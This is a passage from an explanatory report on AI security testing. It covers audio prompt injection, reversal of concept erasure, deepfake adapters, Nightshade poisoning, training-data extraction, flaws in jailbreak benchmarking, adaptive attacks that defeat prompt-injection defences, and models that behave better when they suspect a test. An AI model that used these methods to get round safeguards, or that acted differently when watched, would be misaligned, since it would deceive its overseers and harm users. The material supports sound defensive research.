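Recordings can also carry prompt injections. A user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song, unaware that someone has altered the file. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised such changes as natural room echo. Across 13 models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the attacker's goal, even with user requests the attacker had not prepared for.

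The exception was SpeechGPT, where attacks succeeded between 15% and 42% of the time. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas two similar models use more than 16,300. This supports the idea that sound is easy to attack because it can be finely adjusted.

The attack also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, where it could trigger unauthorised searches, file downloads and e-mails. However, the researchers had local copies of closely matching models and chose recordings that had already worked on those copies. These recordings succeeded 52% to 98% of the time on two agents, depending on the goal, and 14% to 65% of the time on a larger Mistral agent with the same audio encoder but a different language model. This transfer from local copies to commercial agents matches Tan and colleagues' results with text jailbreaks on private models built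 from public ones.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the research on attacks against image generators concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, removes a little of what the network predicts and repeats this many times. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing power. The prompt guides the process because it changes each prediction. If e(c) is the prediction with prompt c and e(∅) the prediction with an empty prompt, the software typically uses

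e(∅) + w[e(c) − e(∅)]

where w is greater than 1. This exaggerates the effect of the prompt, so the picture matches it more closely.

### Adapters that copy a person or a style

A general model can't draw a private individual it has never seen, but fine-tuning can teach it to. In DreamBooth, a common method, the user supplies a few pictures of the subject and pairs them with a rare token. Training ties the token to that subject (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025). Training also uses ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject, so that a model taught one dog doesn't make every dog look like it. The same approach works for an artist's style. With LoRA, the result is a small, shareable adapter.

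People have used such adapters for abuse on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitated identifiable people, mostly on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and many were openly intended for making sexual images. Some targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Download counts don't measure how many images people made or published. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

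A hosted service that edits photographs directly can be abused without an adapter. Zhang and colleagues note that users got Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mainly of women, in late 2025.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure trains a finished model not to draw something, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a gun. One approach reverses the effect of the prompt. If e₀ is the original model's prediction, the new model learns to predict

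e₀(∅) − λ[e₀(c) − e₀(∅)]

when the prompt names the unwanted concept c. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one value with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the word "gun". If λ is 1, the new target is −0.1, so the word now steers the picture away from guns.

An erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then used DreamBooth to teach each resulting model a particular dog from four photographs. The table gives the share of test prompts that still produced a gun, both for ordinary prompts and for those optimised by a search to bring the concept back.

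| Method | Ordinary prompts, before and after | Optimised prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% to 24% | 20% to 51% |
| UCE | 8% to 10% | 36% to 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% to 30% | 64% to 70% |
| SPM | 22% to 24% | 60% to 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% to 14% | 10% to 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% to 8% | 36% to 56% |
| SHACE | 0% to 6% | 10% to 16% |

The optimised prompts often produced images of guns before any fine-tuning, so some of the erasures were weak from the start. The figures for ordinary prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test images, so small differences mean little.

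Li and colleagues, who developed SHACE, found that some attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the input) change little during fine-tuning. SHACE leaves these heads alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. A version without this restriction produced no guns at first but drew them for 34% of ordinary prompts after the dog training. A good score at release therefore doesn't show that an erasure will last.

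Someone can try to restore an erased concept by training the model directly on pictures of it. *Erased or Dormant?* found that DreamBooth quickly restored erased concepts this way, and *LURE* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why fine-tuning can recover them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor comparable methods can guarantee protection against such retraining.

### Removing the pictures before training

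The alternative to erasure is to leave unwanted material out of the training data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ESD, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. Version 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures from the training data, produced 417. Filters miss some pictures, and a developer that finds the gaps later has to retrain the model at great expense. Erasure takes only a short fine-tuning run.

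Filtering should hold up better than erasure against accidental recovery, because the model has less to recover. It probably protects less against a deliberate attacker than it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with dangerous biology, because their attacker needed a large body of specialist text, while a few photographs are enough to teach an image model a new subject. Neither filtering nor erasure protects a private person whose pictures were never in the training data.

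### Poisoned pictures

Artists can use data poisoning to discourage developers from taking their work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *Nightshade* for this purpose. It subtly changes a picture of, say, a dog so that a model in training extracts the features of a cat, but it leaves the caption as "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when asked for dogs.

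Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a chosen prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. Such a small number can work because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most subjects. The damage also spread to related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy". The researchers tested models they had trained further themselves, so the results don't show that the attack has damaged a commercial generator.

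Developers may be able to clean the pictures before training on them. *LightShed* (Foerster et al., 2025) reports a system that detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them. An artist can't update a picture that is already online, so its protection has to withstand cleaning methods invented later.

### Recovering training pictures

Image generators can also reproduce images from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) selected 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 new images from each one's caption. Different starting noise normally produces different images, so a cluster of nearly identical results suggests memorisation. By a strict measure, they recovered 94 training images, about one in 3,700 of those they tried.

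That rate is for pictures especially likely to be memorised, so it would be much lower for a random picture. But a picture doesn't always have to be repeated in the training data to be memorised. Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures the researchers tried, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual pictures in the same test.

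Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, achieved similar results with far less computation. He also found near-copies in which only part of the image varied, such as the pattern on a product photograph. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced these near-copies, although its developers had removed duplicates from its training data.

### Video and voice generators

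The measurements of erasure and extraction above come mostly from still-image models released in 2022. Many video generators also use diffusion, so similar attacks are plausible, but their success rates can't be predicted from these figures. A video model processes many frames together and may memorise movement as well as appearance. A test designed for single images would miss memorised movement.

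Voice generators differ because copying a person's voice is often an advertised feature. Many need only a short recording at the time of use, with no fine-tuning, so removing a voice from the training data wouldn't stop someone from cloning it. The main safeguard is to check that the speaker consented. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical means of checking consent. An impostor could get past the consent step in those products by ticking a box, without attacking the model.

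## How is exposure measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Most tests of a model's defences report an attack success rate (ASR), which depends on the testers' choices as well as on the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open-weight models. Scoring the same answers in two different ways gave ASRs of 96.0% and 2.7%. A company testing its own model's exposure therefore has to decide exactly what it is measuring before it runs any attacks.

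### Planning an assessment

An assessment starts by defining a harm precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, but anyone with the order records can check whether an assistant paid a refund the customer wasn't owed.

The assessors next define the threat model, because a dishonest customer, a supplier of training data and someone who has stolen the weights require different tests. Li and colleagues list stealth and persistence among an attacker's possible goals, and testers who look only for immediate success will miss both. The assessors then list every surface these attackers can reach and choose attacks for each one. At least one attack should target the specific defences in place.

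They should also decide in advance how many attempts, how many hours of expert time and how much computing power to use. Otherwise they can stop as soon as the results look good. After the attacks, they score the results, judge how serious each successful attack would be outside the test and decide what to change. They should test again after any later change to the model, its instructions, its data or its tools, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

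### What each kind of test can find

A benchmark sends a fixed set of requests or attacks to a model. It is inexpensive and repeatable, so it works well for comparing two versions of the same model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) collected 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defended systems. It found no attack that worked well on all of them and no defence that stopped every attack. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the collection. But developers can train against any fixed set, so a low score may mean only that a model has learned to resist those particular attacks.

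A human red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. People can invent new attacks and follow up a partial success, but their time is expensive and their skill varies. An automated attacker, often another language model, can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one, but it optimises for whatever its scoring rule rewards, which may not be a real success. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the StruQ defence, and it learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the attacks by hand.

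In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Bounties continue after release and attract people whom the company would never have hired. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, though, because the company rarely knows how many people looked or how hard they tried.

Risk scoring helps an organisation decide which problems to fix first. In DREAD, a method from software security, assessors score each threat from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then average the five scores. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) applied DREAD to 50 attacks on language models in education. Every average fell between 5.5 and 9, so the scores do little to separate urgent threats from minor ones.

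Averaging the scores also means that an attack can score high because it is easy, even if it does little harm. Ransomware got full marks for damage and affected users but scored only 7 overall, because it is hard to carry out. Using text to make a model generate misleading images scored 8.5, despite getting only 5 for damage. An attack that did no damage could still score 8. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones. An organisation that can estimate losses in money should use those estimates, and otherwise it should at least look at the five scores separately.

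### Why the same attack gets different scores

Researchers use attack success rate (ASR) to mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If testers make ten attempts at each of 50 requests and succeed exactly once on 20 of those requests, their ASR is 4% per attempt and 40% per request.

The results also depend on which requests are tested. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, are for instructions on making bombs, so a model's weakness on that subject counts 24 times. Other datasets contain questions that nobody could answer or that models answer without a jailbreak.

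Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. DeepInception, which wraps a request in science fiction, had an ASR of 32% with one answer per request, while repeatedly rewriting the request had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 answers. When they limited both methods to five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

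Small details of the set-up also have large effects. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers they let a model generate could change the ASR by up to 30%. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models with parts of the prompt switched on and off, including a system prompt that asked for harmless behaviour. Even small changes made a statistically significant difference. Only 10% of the 40 model safety papers they reviewed used statistical methods to analyse the ASR more closely.

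### Did the answer help the attacker?

The simplest judge is a program that searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This way of counting explains most of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 merely translated the harmful request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone.

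StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Souly and colleagues introduced, also asks whether an answer is useful. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the two ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that complies, with 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Incoherent text with the lowest ratings scores 0, just like a refusal.

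Judging answers by searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. The StrongREJECT judge and HarmBench's classifier each overstated it by about 0.01.

Refusal counts are misleading partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. To separate this effect from the model's willingness to answer, Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that got the most compliance from other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. When the researchers applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, the ones that worked best against refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores.

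A model that can no longer write a coherent refusal can look dangerous when it is only broken. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues excluded tampered models that had lost more than a set amount of capability. StrongREJECT can also give a high score to a wrong answer if it is specific and convincing. If the harm is a working exploit, testers have to run the code to see whether it works.

### Can an automated judge be trusted?

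*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges' verdicts with people's ratings of answers produced under attack. On samples in which half the answers were harmful, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, while guessing would have given 50%. Combining their verdicts helped little because the judges often made the same mistakes.

This test was unusually hard because another automated judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, leaving few of the plain refusals that judges easily recognise. The result therefore shows how far a "harmful" verdict can be trusted in an attack experiment, and judges may be much more accurate on ordinary conversations. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the answers (22%) as harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. Their standard for harm was not especially strict, since they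 included answers that complied with the request but were inaccurate.

The share of positive verdicts that are correct is called precision. Suppose an attack stops at the first flagged answer to each request and reports an ASR of 80%. With a precision of 22%, the true rate would be about

0.80 × 0.22 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Attacks that make many attempts suffer most from this problem, because each harmless answer gives the judge another chance to be wrong. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the random-variation method that Hughes and colleagues used had the highest reported ASR of the attacks and the lowest corrected one.

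Collecting more flagged answers per request makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. If ten answers are flagged and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. But judges' errors on the same request tend to be related, so people still need to check a sample of answers. That sample should include answers the judge called safe and cover every attack and model in the test. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives another reason to check. It found that attackers can manipulate automated judges, and that the judges' robustness depends heavily on the model and instructions used.

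### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true probability of success is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

or just under 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

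A bound of 1% may sound reassuring, but attackers can also try more than once. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the true rate is right at the bound, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts will succeed 95% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Testers often send 30 prompts ten times each, and a model may respond to the same prompt the same way every time. If it does so for all 30 prompts, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

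Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the others never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 10% of requests, instead of the 63% expected if every request had a 1% chance per attempt. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker studies an agent's replies and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, before it had learned anything, the ASR was 0% to 1%.

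Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with its usual random sampling. With one answer per request, no judge counted a success. With 100 answers per request, the ASR was 100% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, 50% by a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria and about 42% by an informal human check.

A success rate of only 0.7% per answer would produce the 50%. At that rate, a single pass through 50 requests would show no success about 70% of the time. The requests almost certainly differed in difficulty, so 0.7% is only an illustration. The researchers ran the experiment once, on an old model, but it shows that a single round of refusals can hide a weakness. Testers should report how the ASR grows with the number of attempts, and should repeat the unaltered requests just as often. Without that comparison, they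 can credit an attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

All of these calculations assume that the test uses the same attacks as a real opponent. When it doesn't, the measured ASR can be far too low. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. Their attackers learned from failed attempts and had ample resources to break each defence, and the ASR exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

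The table shows results for prompt injection on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. In the adaptive search, a language model proposed new injections based on the agent's responses to earlier ones, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column gives the share of users' tasks that Gemini completed.

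| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini | Jobs Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
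| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are classifiers that look for attacks, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The attacks used only 80 scenarios, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

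On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have found no weakness. PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini but cut the share of completed jobs from 74% to 39%.

Defences built into the weights did no better. The reported attack success rate against the improved version of SecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated StruQ in every case and circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests. It also had a 98% success rate against RPO, a system prompt optimised to block jailbreaks. Data Sentinel, which tests incoming text with a secret key, failed in every trial.

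Over 500 people also attacked some of the defended agents in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

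Defenders can reply that some of the automated attackers had unusual advantages. The one trained by reinforcement learning received a description of each defence, and the search-based one had access to the classifiers' confidence scores. A real service might also block an attacker long before the 800th attempt. The human competitors had less help, since nobody told them that a defence might be in place. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much work it would take. Their results refute claims that these defences are robust, but a filter that stops careless attackers may still be worth having.

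They also left out a class of defence that might have withstood the attacks. CaMeL and similar systems plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new actions. Against these systems, the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, the agent can't do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads.

Training against attacks may also have improved since 2025. Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise, and that the attacks have to be optimised against the model while it trains. OpenAI's later gains with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained against automated attackers, fit that view. But OpenAI measured those gains mostly with its own attackers, so they don't yet fully show that the model can resist others.

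### Measuring effort

If a determined attacker will eventually succeed, the useful measure is how many expert hours, queries or dollars the first success takes. The UK AI Security Institute measured time, which rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours, and FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars. Even a low ASR can give little protection. If each attempt costs two cents and has an independent 1% chance of success, the first success costs $2 on average.

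These averages can mislead when they leave out failed attacks. For GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to the first success, but they calculated it only from the 47% of scenarios in which the search succeeded. Since the search failed in the other 53%, the median over all scenarios must be above the 800-query limit. Testers should report the failure rate with any average, or show the share of scenarios broken after 10, 100 and 800 queries.

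Expert hours also depend on the experts' skill and on how much the company tells them, so an effort figure is most useful for comparing two versions of a system under the same conditions.

### Models that suspect a test

Some recent models remark in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. This matters if they then behave differently. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of evaluation runs and misbehaves in 0.5% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing. The evaluation would report

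0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real use, its rate there would be 4.55%, more than three times as high.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that treats a bank account as fictional may empty it, even if it would not empty a real one. A backdoor triggered by a sign of real use deliberately creates a similar gap between behavior in tests and in real use, whatever the model would say if asked about its situation.

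Testers can narrow the gap by using realistic material, such as real requests with the personal details replaced, and by hiding a few attacks among many ordinary jobs. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the results differ, the lower figure is not a safe estimate of behaviour in use. Matching results don't rule out the problem, because the model may have detected a clue that the testers overlooked, even if its output doesn't mention one. Measurement therefore includes monitoring after release.

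### A worked assessment

Suppose a furniture shop called Larkfield has used a hosted service to fine-tune a model on 6,000 past customer conversations. The model reads incoming e-mail, looks up orders and issues refunds. Larkfield wants to keep it from issuing refunds that nobody is owed, sending one customer's data to another person, or giving dangerous advice in the company's name.

Larkfield's main attacker is a dishonest customer who has several e-mail addresses, a few days and a few hundred dollars, but no access to the weights. Another is a stranger who hides instructions in a document that an honest customer forwards. Customers also wrote half of the training data, so Larkfield can't rule out poisoning.

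The company sets a budget of three testers for two days and 200 automated attempts per scenario. The testers place their attacks among copies of ordinary e-mails, and two people check each reported success. The results in the table are invented.

| Surface | Test | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Send 300 harmful requests, five times each, to the original and tuned models | Useful harmful answers to 2% of requests before tuning and 11% after | Add refusals to the data, retrain and repeat the test |
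| Training data | Trace the conversations to their sources and have an auditing agent examine the model | No sign of a backdoor | Continue, but set limits that hold even if the audit missed one |
| Customers' e-mails | Three testers try to get refunds they aren't owed | First success after 40 minutes | Let the model only propose refunds, and have software check them |
| Hidden instructions | An automated attacker tries to get other customers' data in 50 scenarios | Success in 9 scenarios (18%) | Give the model access only to the records of a customer who has logged in |
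| Refund software | Send it 3,000 invalid refund commands directly, without the model | It accepted none | Review the code, then release it |
| System prompt | Ask the model for its instructions | Testers recovered them in minutes | Accept the leak, because the prompt contains no secrets |

Larkfield's most important decision is to limit automatic refunds. The new software refunds only real orders that haven't already been refunded, and only up to $60. A person approves anything larger. If automatic refunds reach $1,500 in a day, the software stops issuing them until someone investigates. In a second round, the testers still talk the model into proposing false refunds in 40% of attempts, but Larkfield can lose at most $1,500 a day without a person's approval. That limit holds whether the model's true ASR is 1% or 40%, so Larkfield no longer needs to know the exact rate.

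No such rule can check advice, so for advice the company has to rely on the measured rate. After retraining, the model gives useful harmful answers to 2 of the 300 requests, or 0.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2%. These figures apply only to similar requests tried five times each. Larkfield decides that this rate is acceptable for a furniture shop when combined with an outside filter. A company whose model gave medical advice might decide otherwise on the same numbers.

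Six months later, Larkfield wants the assistant to open links in customers' e-mails. The weights haven't changed, so the fine-tuning results still apply. But opening a web address gives the model a new way to send data out, so the company has to rerun the tests for hidden instructions before it turns the feature on.
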